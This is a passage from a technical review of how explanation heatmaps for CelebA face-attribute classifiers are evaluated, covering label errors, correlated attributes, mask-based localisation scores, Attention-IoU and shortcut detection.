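| Eyeglasses | 99.7% | 0.02 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 98.3% | 0.07 | 2% | 21% |
| Bald | 98.2% | 0.08 | 43% | 0.4% |
| No Beard | 96.6% | 0.08 | 1% | 39% |
| Wearing Necklace | 95.1% | 0.23 | 56% | 5% |
| Blond Hair | 89.9% | 0.08 | not checked | not checked |
| Smiling | 85.9% | 0.08 | not checked | not checked |
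| Wavy Hair | 70.1% | 0.19 | not checked | not checked |
| High Cheekbones | 48.8% | 0.14 | not checked | not checked |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the necklace errors arose because the company labelled the full photographs, while the annotators saw the crops, which often cut off the neck. If a necklace lies outside the crop, a network can only predict its presence from other cues, such as makeup. A heatmap cannot mark the necklace in that image, so scoring the heatmap against a necklace mask is meaningless.

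The errors in Mouth Slightly Open are less obvious. About 52% of the images are labelled "no", and 21% of those labels are wrong. With the few errors among the "yes" labels, about 12% of all the labels are wrong. If the errors were random, even a network that classified every mouth correctly would match only about 88% of the labels. But when Wu and colleagues trained four networks on the original labels, all of them matched about 94%. The networks must have learned to reproduce many of the errors, so the labellers probably followed a rule of their own, such as ignoring a narrow gap between the lips.

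After Wu and colleagues corrected the labels, the share of faces labelled as having an open mouth rose from 48% to 63%. Networks trained on the original labels matched 85% to 86% of the corrected ones, while networks trained on the corrected labels matched over 95%. Wu and colleagues also used Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to average heatmaps over the test images for one of the four network designs. The average heatmap was concentrated on the mouth only when the network had been trained on the corrected labels.

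A test against a mouth mask would therefore have scored Score-CAM poorly on the first network, perhaps unfairly, since that network had learned a different concept. The evidence is limited to one design and one explanation method, and the researchers compared the maps by eye. A different rule about how far the lips must part does not alone explain why the first map had no clear focus on the mouth, because such a rule still concerns the mouth.

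High Cheekbones shows that labels can be fairly consistent without having a clear meaning. The two annotators agreed no more often than chance, yet the original labels differed in only 343 of the 5,068 pairs. The company may have had a convention that outsiders could not guess, although it may also have copied labels between duplicates. Park and He found that High Cheekbones and Smiling belong to the same group of correlated attributes, so the labellers may have marked cheeks raised by a smile. If so, a heatmap for High Cheekbones that marks the mouth could be correct.

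Relabelling could not produce a set of correct labels for Attractive, on which the annotators agreed 62% of the time. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Park and He applied Grad-CAM to the 64 faces that a network rated most attractive in each group. On average, the maps marked the centre of the face for young women and mainly the upper forehead for older men. Nobody can say which region a correct map should mark, so the difference could come from the network or from Grad-CAM.

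Other audits give very different error rates, partly because they count different things. Lingenfelter, Davis and Hand (2022), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset*, estimate that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. With 40 labels per image, an independent error rate of only 1% per label would produce this result, since $1 - 0.99^{40} = 0.33$. They also find that the labels for several attributes are too inconsistent for any network to predict reliably, which is a more serious problem for tests of explanations.

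*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports that a manual check of a subset of CelebA found errors in 15 of 100 random images. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues found that 85% of the labels they checked were correct. According to Wu and colleagues, that check used 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images for each attribute. Most attributes are uncommon, so this sample overrepresents "yes" labels, which are wrong more often than "no" labels. The label error rate in the whole collection is therefore probably lower than 15%.

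### Attributes that occur together

Even perfect labels would leave the second problem, which is that many attributes predict one another. Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, counted how often blond hair coincides with other properties of the hair:

| | Blond | Not blond |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 29,983 | 172,616 |
| Wavy hair | 13,889 (46%) | 50,855 (29%) |
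| Bald or wearing a hat | 166 (0.6%) | 14,176 (8.2%) |

Images labelled Blond are more than one and a half times as likely as other images to show wavy hair, and much less likely to show a bald head or a hat. Some of this follows from what the labels mean, since a bald person has no hair colour to record. Noohdani and colleagues conclude that the amount of visible hair is correlated with the label Blond.

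Hair colour and waviness are co-located features, meaning they occupy the same pixels. If a network recognises blond hair partly by its waves, a heatmap that marks the hair is faithful and scores highly against the hair mask. But a user would probably conclude that the network had recognised the colour. Comparing the heatmap with the mask cannot reveal this mistake, whichever attribution method produced the heatmap.

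But the correlation is weak. About 21% of the wavy-haired images are blond, compared with 12% of the others, so a network that relied on waves alone would predict blond hair badly. The exact percentages are uncertain, because annotators often disagree about what counts as wavy.

Makeup and gender are much more closely connected. Park and He report a correlation of −0.79 between Wearing Lipstick and Male, and 0.80 between Wearing Lipstick and Heavy Makeup. When two labels each divide the images roughly in half, a correlation of −0.79 means they take opposite values in about $(1 + 0.79)/2$, or 90%, of the images. Guessing "lipstick" for every face not labelled Male would therefore match the lipstick label about as often as Wu and colleagues' two annotators matched each other (87%).

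A network can predict lipstick well without looking at the lips, so a low score against a lip mask does not prove that a heatmap is wrong. Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found extreme gender imbalance in 13 of the 40 attributes, so other attributes have the same problem.

### Properties that nobody labelled

Researchers can count how often two labelled attributes coincide, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so Noohdani and colleagues judged it by looking at the images. They found that short hair was more common among people who were not blond. Serianni and colleagues mention hair length and the visible area of hair as hidden biases that others had noticed. They also suspect that an unlabelled property explains their own results for blond hair, which hardly changed when they resampled the training images by gender.

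Balancing the labelled attributes can leave such a difference in place. Suppose a researcher selects 100 blond women, 100 other women, 100 blond men and 100 other men, so that gender no longer predicts hair colour. Suppose also that 90 of the blond women have long hair, as do 70 of the other women and 10 of the men in each group. Then 100 of the 200 blond people have long hair, compared with 80 of the 200 others. Hair length still predicts hair colour, but a check of only gender and hair colour would show a balanced dataset.

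A heatmap that extends down to the shoulders may therefore be correct. Researchers cannot check this by comparing the network's accuracy on long and short hair, because CelebA has no label for hair length.

### Celebrities and rare combinations

The people in CelebA are public figures, and Park and He argue that the photographs reflect media conventions about who is visible and how they should look. Among the 10,136 images in Wu and colleagues' duplicate pairs, 74% are labelled Young, 5% Eyeglasses and 3% Bald. These percentages may differ somewhat in the whole collection, since some kinds of photograph are probably copied more often than others.

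The selection can also create correlations. If the media show older men more often than older women, age and gender will be correlated in the dataset even if they are unrelated in the population. A network may then use signs of age to predict Male. A heatmap that marks grey hair or wrinkles could be accurate for this network but provide little information about networks trained on other faces.

Some combinations, such as blond men, are too rare for precise results. When Serianni and colleagues compared their networks' accuracy across groups, they left out any group that made up less than 1% of the test set. Their test set was 15% of CelebAMask-HQ, or about 4,500 images, so a group needed only about 45 images to be included. If a network classifies half of a group that small correctly, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. Average heatmap scores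 for so few faces are also uncertain, and these are often the faces on which a shortcut fails.

Label errors also make up a larger share of scarce groups. Wu and colleagues judged the label Male to be wrong in 4.2% of the images that have it. Suppose 2% of men and 25% of women are blond, and the errors are unrelated to hair colour. Of 1,000 images labelled Male, 958 show men, about 19 of them blond, and 42 show women, about 10 of them blond. About a third of the images labelled as blond men would then show women. A network that correctly classified them as women would be marked wrong, and researchers might take its lower accuracy on this group as evidence of a shortcut.

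### What rebalancing, relabelling and other datasets can repair

Rebalancing means choosing or weighting images so that two attributes no longer vary together. Rebalancing the training images makes a network less likely to use one attribute as a shortcut for the other, but researchers then have to explain a new network. If they rebalance only the test images, the network stays the same, and they can see which of the two attributes its predictions follow.

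Rebalancing works well for a correlation between labelled attributes if every combination is common enough. As Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset. For blond and wavy hair, the smallest of the four groups has 13,889 images, so a balanced set can contain 55,556 images, or 27% of CelebA. For blond hair and the combined category of baldness and hats, the smallest group has 166 images, so a balanced set can contain only 664.

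Weighting keeps all the images, but each of those 166 would have to count as much as 954 images from the largest group. Delzer and Bender warn that large networks can memorise such small groups instead of learning a rule that works on new images. They also found that choosing between models was unreliable when the validation data contained small groups.

Rebalancing cannot correct wrong labels, add kinds of people missing from the collection, or deliberately balance a property that has no label. It may also concentrate errors, because it gives more weight to rare groups.

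Relabelling can fix some of these problems. For No Beard, the two annotators agreed on 97% of the images although 39% of CelebA's "no" labels were wrong, so a clear definition should produce much better labels. Annotators could also record hair length, now a hidden property, so that researchers can balance it. Wu and colleagues added a third value, "information not visible", to their corrected labels for Mouth Slightly Open. It covers 797 images in which something such as a microphone hides the mouth, and researchers can leave these images out of a test against a mouth mask.

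Wu and colleagues labelled 60,858 images by hand to correct a single attribute. To reduce this kind of work, *Identifying Incorrect Annotations* trains networks on part of the data and looks for labels in the rest that conflict with their predictions. Of the 100 most suspicious images, 67 had errors, compared with 15 of 100 random ones. However, this search is likely to miss errors that follow a rule, because the networks learn the rule too. Wu and colleagues reduced this risk by training their classifiers on labels that people had already corrected.

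Other face datasets offer more labels than CelebA, but not always better ones. Labeled Faces in the Wild has 73 attributes but only 13,233 images, according to *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2023). MAAD-Face has about 15 times as many labels as CelebA, which should make it easier to assemble rare groups. But its size does not remove the correlations between attributes, so researchers would still have to measure and balance them before using it as a test.

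## Comparing heatmaps with the part of the face an attribute names

CelebA's masks allow a simple test of heatmaps on real faces. A smile changes the mouth, so the tester expects a network that recognises smiles to rely on the mouth. Relevance elsewhere counts against the explanation method. The test needs no synthetic images and can be run on thousands of photographs. But it is fair only if the network relies on the part of the face that the attribute names, and the correlations and label errors in CelebA can easily lead it to rely on something else.

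### A mouth box and a face parser

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, used a smile test to evaluate LEX, a method that trains a second network, the selector, to choose a small part of each image. LEX fills in the rest with substitute pixels, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. The test compares the selected part with a rectangle centred between the corners of the mouth, which are two of CelebA's landmarks. The rectangle is tilted with the mouth, as wide as the mouth, and twice as high as it is wide. In an image 128 pixels wide, a 36-pixel mouth would give a rectangle of 36 × 72 = 2,592 pixels, which is 16% of the image and includes much of the nose and chin.

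This measure counts only pixels selected outside the box as errors, so unlike IoU, it does not penalize a method that marks one corner of the mouth and leaves the rest of the box empty. Senetaire and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a hypothesis that the network should look at this region. In another test, they placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of clothing and let only one of the two determine the label, so they knew which half was uninformative. There is no such guarantee for the rest of a smiling face, because smiles also raise the cheeks and narrow the eyes. A heatmap that correctly marked these signs would lose points.

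The test also compares explanations of different models. The LIME and SHAP maps explain an ordinary classifier with an accuracy of 92%. The LEX map explains the selector and classifier together, and the selector learns from the true labels, not from the classifier's predictions. A better score for LEX would show that it finds pixels informative about smiles, not that it explains a given classifier more faithfully.

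A selector can pass information through the shape of its selection. In one version of the digit test, it drew the digit in both halves of the picture, which made the classifier's task easier. In the smile test, a selector could in principle keep the upper half of the box for smiling faces and the lower half for the others. It would make no errors because it would stay inside the box, but the classifier could infer the answer from which half was kept, without using the mouth.

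Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, applied the same kind of test to a range of CelebA attributes. IG² is a variant of integrated gradients that changes the face step by step until the network's internal description of it resembles that of a reference face without the attribute. It adds up the gradients along this path instead of one that starts from a black picture. Zhuo and Ge judge a method by "its ability to accurately emphasize the image region associated with the explained label". A face parser, a network that divides a face into parts, produced the regions, so the heatmaps are judged against regions that include the parser's mistakes.

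The comparison covered seven methods on a MobileNet-v2 network with one output for each of the 40 attributes. In the table, AUC measures how well the relevance separates pixels in the region from the rest, as in the lesion tests. The next column is essentially the relevance mass. The last column comes from a deletion test, which needs no mask, and lower values are better. Guided IG adapts its path to the gradients, Expected IG uses real faces as baselines, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling.

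| Method | AUC for the region | Relevance in the region | Confidence during deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG² | 0.795 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0.197 |
| Gradient | 0.748 | 0.211 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.705 | 0.175 | 0.314 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.699 | 0.179 | 0.309 |
| Expected IG | 0.698 | 0.189 | 0.293 |
| Guided IG | 0.653 | 0.225 | 0.370 |

Relevance mass and AUC, the two scores that compare a heatmap with the mask, hardly agree. Their rank correlation is only 0.11, and Guided IG comes first on relevance mass but last on AUC. Zhuo and Ge describe Guided IG's maps as less noisy but incomplete, which would explain the difference. A few strong pixels in the right place raise the relevance mass, but AUC falls if most of the region has no relevance.

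The plain gradient beats integrated gradients in every column, the reverse of their order in CLEVR-XAI. Zhuo and Ge blame the black baseline, which makes integrated gradients ignore dark pixels such as those of black hair.

Even the best methods put less than a quarter of their relevance in the part of the face the attribute names, and the mask cannot show whether the relevance elsewhere is an error.

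Zhuo and Ge also used the masks to study the settings of their method, IG². On 300 faces, it scored best when the reference face differed in the explained attribute but was similar in the others, and they recommend such references. With these references, the map for a face with earrings highlighted the earrings. This setting brings the maps closer to what people expect, but it might be less faithful if the network actually recognised earrings by the hairstyle or makeup that goes with them.

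### One explanation method with hit rates from 0% to 93%

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that comparing explanations with masks drawn by people mainly evaluates the network, not the explanation method. They showed this on chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. They trained a network to recognise 14 conditions, then made two versions of it with extra training. This training rewarded Grad-CAM maps inside the outlined region for one version and outside it for the other. They used Grad-CAM as the explanation method throughout.

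The table shows the results for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and widening of the central part of the chest. AUC measures how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without it. The hit rate is the pointing-game score, with the outline as the mask.

| Network | AUC, collapsed lung | Hit rate | AUC, widened chest centre | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
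| Trained towards the outline | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outline | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

A researcher who tested Grad-CAM on only one of these networks could conclude that it was excellent or useless, depending on which network they chose. They could not detect this problem from the networks' accuracy, because the two modified versions diagnose about equally well.

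The result doesn't show that the modified networks look at different parts of the X-ray. The extra training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\big\lVert H(x) - M(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $H(x)$ is the heatmap rescaled to values between 0 and 1, $M(x)$ is the mask, $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The network can reduce this term by relying more on the region. It can also keep its old way of making predictions and change only the heatmap.

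An example with faces shows how the second is possible. Many networks, including ResNet-50, compute the score by averaging each of the last feature maps over the whole grid and adding up the averages with fixed weights. Suppose training adds two patterns of equal total strength, one active at the mouth with a weight of +5 and the other active in a corner of the picture with a weight of −5. They cancel out in the score, but Grad-CAM discards the negative part, so the map now shows strong relevance at the mouth.

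A higher localisation score after training on explanations is therefore no evidence of greater faithfulness. Testing faithfulness would require removing the region and checking whether the classifier's score falls by more than it did before the training. In the X-ray experiment, it seems unlikely that a network could judge the width of the central chest so well from the rest of the image, so training it away from the outline probably changed the heatmap more than the diagnosis.

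The change in score for Grad-CAM is also larger than most. In a second experiment, Baniecki and colleagues trained three types of network, two of them transformers, towards and away from the masks. They produced the maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or LRP. The difference in relevance mass between the two directions exceeded 0.1 in only 3 of the 23 combinations they report, and for LRP it was close to zero. The network does affect the score, but how much depends on the method and the type of network.

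With a simple model such as logistic regression, a tester can avoid this problem by deriving the key from the model's weights. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a wrong explanation is then clearly due to the explanation method. A tester can't read the weights of a deep face classifier in this way.

Face masks are in one respect a weaker reference for checking heatmaps than synthetic masks. A mouth mask shows only where the mouth is. The tester has to assume that the features that determine the label in the data, and those that influence the model, are in that region.

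### Attention-IoU and its check on birds

If a region score depends so much on the network, it might be more useful for examining networks than for ranking explanation methods. Serianni and colleagues use their score, Attention-IoU, this way. It measures how well a Grad-CAM map agrees with a mask or with the map for another attribute. Low agreement between the lipstick map and the mouth would then suggest that the network predicts lipstick from something other than the mouth. They reverse the usual test by assuming the heatmap is correct and drawing conclusions about the network.

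Serianni and colleagues first had to adapt Grad-CAM. A network that answers yes or no for each attribute gives a positive score for "yes" and a negative one for "no", but standard Grad-CAM marks only evidence for "yes". They therefore take the gradient of the score's absolute value, so the map shows evidence for whichever answer the network gives.

To compute Attention-IoU, divide each map by its sum, so that its values add up to 1. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the values of the two rescaled maps in cell $i$,

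$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i \left(\frac{a_i + b_i}{2}\right)^2}$$

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. Suppose the first map has all its mass on one cell, and the second splits its mass evenly between that cell and another. The numerator is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The two maps average 0.75 in the first cell and 0.25 in the second, so the denominator is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the score is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Ordinary IoU would be 0.5, since the maps share one cell out of two.

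If the first map is a one-cell mask and the second is a heatmap with half of its relevance outside that cell, the score is 0.8. Spreading that half thinly over the other 48 cells of a 7 × 7 grid would raise the score to 0.89. A heatmap can therefore score high even when much of its relevance is misplaced.

Serianni and colleagues call the score size-invariant, because enlarging both maps together doesn't change it. But the size of the mask still matters. For a heatmap that marks everything evenly and a mask that covers a share $s$ of the grid, the formula gives

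$$\frac{4}{3 + 1/s}$$

A heatmap with no information about location scores 0.63 on a hair mask with $s = 0.3$ and 0.08 on a mouth mask with $s = 0.02$. The hair score is about eight times as high, so differences in score between attributes with different masks partly reflect mask size.

Serianni and colleagues checked the score on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of training birds on a matching background from 50%, where the background is useless, to 100%, where it predicts the label perfectly. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks at each level and tested them on birds with evenly mixed backgrounds.

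As the share rose from 50% to 100%, the average agreement between the heatmap and the bird mask fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%, which is independent evidence that the networks came to rely on the background. In relative terms, agreement fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%, so the two moved in the same direction but not in proportion, although Serianni and colleagues write that agreement almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease in accuracy.

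The check supports using Attention-IoU to measure a large shift from an object to its background, averaged over thousands of images. It gives weaker support for using Attention-IoU to make fine distinctions on faces, where neighbouring features may fall within the same grid cell.

### Lipstick, eyeglasses and moustaches

For CelebA, Serianni and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CelebAMask-HQ photographs and compared the heatmaps for 17 attributes with the masks of the matching face parts. Unlike on Waterbirds, the mask score had no strong relation to worst-group accuracy. Wearing Lipstick had fairly high accuracy but a relatively low mask score, and its heatmaps highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth.

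The low score may partly reflect the small size of the mouth. Comparing two attributes against the same mask is fairer, and the lipstick map agreed with the mouth mask only slightly better than the Male map did. The lipstick and Male maps also agreed closely with each other. Their Attention-IoU was 0.94, the highest of all the attributes compared with Male. The lowest was 0.63, for Black Hair.

Serianni and colleagues infer that the strong correlation between the labels makes the networks attend to features relevant to Male instead of the mouth. The evidence fits this, but part of the 0.94 follows from the way they compute the maps. If a network's lipstick score were always the negative of its Male score, the absolute values of the two scores would be equal, so the gradients and the maps would be identical and Attention-IoU would be 1. In the actual networks, the predictions for the two attributes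 had a correlation of 0.88 in absolute value, so very similar maps are not surprising.

The score also doesn't show which attribute the network uses to predict the other. The network may infer lipstick from signs of gender, infer gender from makeup, or use makeup for both. Heavy Makeup is strongly correlated with Wearing Lipstick in CelebA, so relevance around the eyes could come from eye makeup. To correct the network, a user would need to know which of the three it does.

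Attributes that depart from the general trend are more informative, since the correlation between predictions cannot explain their scores. In the clearest example, predictions for Eyeglasses had a correlation of only 0.26 with those for Male, but the two attributes' heatmaps had an Attention-IoU of 0.86. Serianni and colleagues suspected that the two attributes depend on different features in the same place. The networks might use the glasses for Eyeglasses and the eyes or eyebrows for Male, and the heatmaps would then mark the same area for both.

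To test this, they trained one set of networks to predict Male only on faces with glasses and another only on faces without them. They reasoned that if both attributes depended on the same features, the networks would still mark the eye region for Male when everyone wore glasses. Instead, the map moved mainly to the mouth and differed starkly from the map for faces without glasses. They concluded that the high agreement came from different features in the same place.

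The contrast between the two maps suggests that the networks use the eyes or eyebrows to predict Male and that glasses cover these features. The move to the mouth alone would not show this, because it could also happen if the original networks had used glasses as a sign of Male. That sign would become useless once everyone wore glasses. The other set of networks helps to rule this out. Glasses are just as useless a sign when nobody wears them, so both maps should have moved away from the eyes in the same way. The evidence about the original networks is still indirect, because both sets of networks were new.

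Nearly everyone labelled Mustache is also labelled Male, but a face without a moustache could belong to either group. The heatmaps for the two attributes had an Attention-IoU of 0.94 on faces not labelled Male. On faces labelled Male, it was 0.84 for those with a moustache and 0.82 for those without. Serianni and colleagues conclude that the networks rely heavily on Male to rule out a moustache. But a bare upper lip is evidence for both "no moustache" and "not male". A network that used the upper lip to classify both attributes would also produce similar maps, and that would be a valid way to recognise a moustache.

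### Resampling blond and wavy hair

When comparing two hair attributes, Serianni and colleagues also changed the training data to test an explanation. The networks' predictions for Blond Hair and Wavy Hair correlated about equally strongly with their predictions for Male (0.34 and 0.37 in absolute value). But the map for Blond Hair was closer to the map for Male, with an Attention-IoU of 0.72 compared with 0.65 for Wavy Hair. The Blond Hair map differed from the Wavy Hair map mainly by highlighting the areas around the eyes and nose more.

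They trained new networks on equally sized subsets in which the correlation between the hair label and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. If the network's use of gender came from this correlation, the agreement between the two maps should fall as the correlation weakened. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if there is no trend. It was 0.785 for wavy hair and 0.007 for blond hair.

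Serianni and colleagues infer that the correlation between the labels causes the result for wavy hair, but that an unlabelled confounder may link blond hair with Male. They warn that rebalancing the data by gender may therefore do little to reduce bias for blond hair. Researchers often use the pairing of blond hair and Male to test methods for removing bias.

A hidden confounder such as hair length is possible, but the results can be explained without one. Light eyebrows are direct evidence of blond hair but not of wavy hair, so a network that used them to predict hair colour would mark the area around the eyes for blond hair but not for wavy hair. Changing the proportion of men in the training data would not make the eyebrows less informative, so the map could stay the same. Eyebrows are also among the regions that the networks mark most strongly for Male, which would raise the agreement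 between the maps for blond hair and Male even though the network would have no bias to correct.

The result for wavy hair may also be partly due to its unreliable labels. The networks did worse on this attribute, with a normalised average precision of 0.80 compared with 0.96 for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues mention inconsistent labels as a possible reason for the difference between the original maps. Noisy labels could also make a network more sensitive to resampling. When the hair predicts the label poorly, a correlation with gender improves the predictions more, so the network is more likely to learn to use gender when the correlation is strong and to ignore it when the correlation is weak.

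Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap contains only spatial information, not colour, shape or texture. This particularly limits the blond hair experiment. As the correlation weakened, the networks could have switched from gendered features near the eyes to eyebrow colour, and the heatmaps would barely have changed.

Repeating the main comparisons with EfficientNetV2-S, another convolutional network, gave similar patterns, so ResNet-50 is unlikely to explain them alone. But Grad-CAM produced all the maps, and no test checked how the original networks responded when part of the face was removed or altered. An error common to Grad-CAM maps could therefore affect both sets of results.

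### Baselines for aligned faces

In CelebA's aligned images, the eyes and mouth are in nearly the same place in every picture. A map can therefore do well against a mouth mask without depending on the image or the network. Suppose the mouth mask is a rectangle of 36 × 20 pixels, and the mouth in a typical face is 4 pixels to one side of its average position and 3 pixels above or below it. A map that marks the average rectangle on every face has

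$$\frac{32 \times 17}{36 \times 20} = 76\%$$

of its relevance inside the mask. A random map on an image of 128 × 128 pixels would have about 4%. A heatmap with 60% would look impressive next to the random map, but it would do worse than a rectangle that someone drew once and never changed.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, July 2026) applies a stricter rule to heatmaps for a network that detects AI-generated product photographs. A heatmap is accepted as an explanation only if it beats the best of three control maps that don't depend on the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map of the image. To compare maps, the study deletes the region each one highlights and measures how much the detector's score changes. The confidence interval for the heatmap's advantage over the control must lie entirely above zero. It calculates this interval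 by resampling whole scenes, because several of the edited images share a background and so aren't independent observations.

Kuturin and colleagues had 368 images in which an AI tool had edited a known region, so they could also measure how well each heatmap located the edit. The heatmap with the best location score only matched the centre blob. However, that heatmap beat the controls in the deletion test, while the centre blob did not. The location score alone therefore could not distinguish a map that reflected the detector's behaviour from one unrelated to it.

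The study also adds newer evidence for the objection of Baniecki and colleagues. For the final detector, 12 of 17 maps passed the deletion test on edited images and 8 passed on fully generated ones. For an earlier detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited images as real, no map did measurably better than a random one. The ranking of the methods depended on whether the detector responded to the edits. Kuturin and colleagues stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and that failing it doesn't prove that a map is uninformative.

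They excluded real photographs that contained faces, so applying their rule to CelebA extends their work. The controls would have to change, because the centre of an aligned portrait is usually close to the nose. For a mouth test, the natural control is the average mouth mask, calculated from other faces. An edge map is also a useful control, since lips, eyes and glasses all have strong outlines.

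A third control would swap heatmaps between faces. If one smiling person's heatmap scores as well against another person's mouth mask as against the correct mask, the score reflects only the average position of the relevance. The same control would help with Attention-IoU. Even the attribute whose map least resembled the map for Male scored 0.63, and without a fixed or swapped map for comparison, it is unclear how much of this comes from the alignment of the faces.

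Testers could also remove the advantage of fixed maps by using the original, unaligned photographs, in which faces vary in position and size. They would need to train the network on such images too, because one trained only on aligned faces may respond erratically when the mouth is in a different place.

A feature at the mouth may also contain information from other parts of the face, a problem that no spatial baseline solves. Each filter in a convolutional network combines neighbouring values, so the area of the image that affects a single cell grows from layer to layer. In the last grid of ResNet-50, this area is larger than the whole 224-pixel image. The cell over the mouth can therefore respond to the eyes or the hair, and a Grad-CAM map that marks only this cell doesn't prove that the network used the pixels of the mouth. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem in their grid test by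 disconnecting the tiles, but an ordinary network still combines information from different parts of a face.

A tester can measure such leakage by replacing the eyes and hair with another person's while leaving the mouth unchanged. If the features in the mouth cell change, they depend on more than the mouth. If the smile score changes as well, a mouth-only heatmap omits something the network uses, even though it scores perfectly against the mask.

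## Whether heatmaps reveal shortcuts in face classifiers

People often use heatmaps to find out whether a classifier has learned a shortcut. To test whether this works, researchers can train a network on images in which an unwanted feature predicts the label, confirm without heatmaps that the network relies on that feature, and then check whether a user would notice this reliance from the heatmaps.

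Whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut depends largely on where the shortcut is in the image. A watermark in the corner of a photograph is separate from the subject, so relevance there stands out. Gender, which predicts hair colour in CelebA, affects the hair, eyebrows, jaw and makeup. A heatmap can mark these areas, but users expect a face classifier to rely on several of them anyway.

### A watermark in smiling faces

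In April 2026, Delzer and Bender built both kinds of shortcut into small datasets drawn from CelebA. For CelebA Smiling, they added a watermark to the lower right corner of every photograph and varied its opacity from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). For CelebA Blond, they used the existing label Male as a shortcut for hair colour. A third dataset, Squares, consists of synthetic images with a small red square in a random position. The label depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.

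Each dataset has 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, with half of the images in each class. The researchers planted the shortcut by choosing how many images of each combination to include. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, 490 of the 500 smiling faces have a bold watermark and 10 have a faint one, and these numbers are reversed for the 500 other faces. In the asymmetric version, one class has 250 images of each kind and the other has 490 and 10, so the shortcut is less reliable.

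They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each version. The table shows each model's accuracy on validation images with the same shortcut, then its average and worst-case accuracy on new test images. The average weights the four combinations of class and shortcut equally, and the worst case is the combination with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Validation | Test, average | Test, worst |
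|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 1.0% |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 40.6% |

On a symmetric dataset, a network that used only the shortcut would score 98% in validation, 50% on average in the test and 0% on the worst combination. The smile network came close to these scores, so it must have relied mainly on the watermark. The hair networks also did badly on one combination, but they depended less on their shortcut. Delzer and Bender suggest that gender is harder to exploit because a network has to combine many simpler features to recognise it.

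The LRP heatmaps shown in the paper for the smile network make the watermark conspicuous. In some smiling faces, the watermark has strong positive relevance while the mouth has almost none. In one face without a smile, the mouth counts as evidence for "not smiling" and the bold watermark as evidence against it. A user would see immediately that something outside the face affected the prediction.

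These are selected examples, and the heatmaps alone would not prove that the network had learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps marked a watermark about equally strongly whether or not it had been a useful shortcut in training. The interpretation is secure here because the test accuracy was 51%. The heatmaps also don't show which property of the watermark matters. A user could easily conclude that its presence signals a smile, although every photograph has a watermark and only the opacity differs.

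### Gender in hair-colour classifiers

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, looked for the gender shortcut in a small convolutional network that classified CelebA faces as blond or dark-haired. They calculated how much each feature in the network's second-to-last layer contributed to a class on average, then projected each of the top five features onto the five photographs that activated it most strongly. The resulting heatmaps marked the hair, forehead and eyes, and none made the gender shortcut obvious.

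The alternative they proposed uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from them. Their version used 32 numbers for a CelebA face, and its training encouraged each number to control a separate property. To find properties related to hair colour, they measured how far apart the values of each number $z_j$ were in the two classes. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the class from all 32 numbers and added up the sizes of the weights on each one:

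$$\text{pred}(z_j) = \sum_c |\theta_{jc}|$$

Here $\theta_{jc}$ is the weight that connects number $j$ to class $c$. To find out what a highly ranked number represents, a user can perform a traversal, which means changing only that number, from its lowest value in the dataset to its highest, and rebuilding the face at each step. One number, whose traversal changed the apparent gender of the face, ranked third of 32 on both measures, so a user who checked the top three would have found it.

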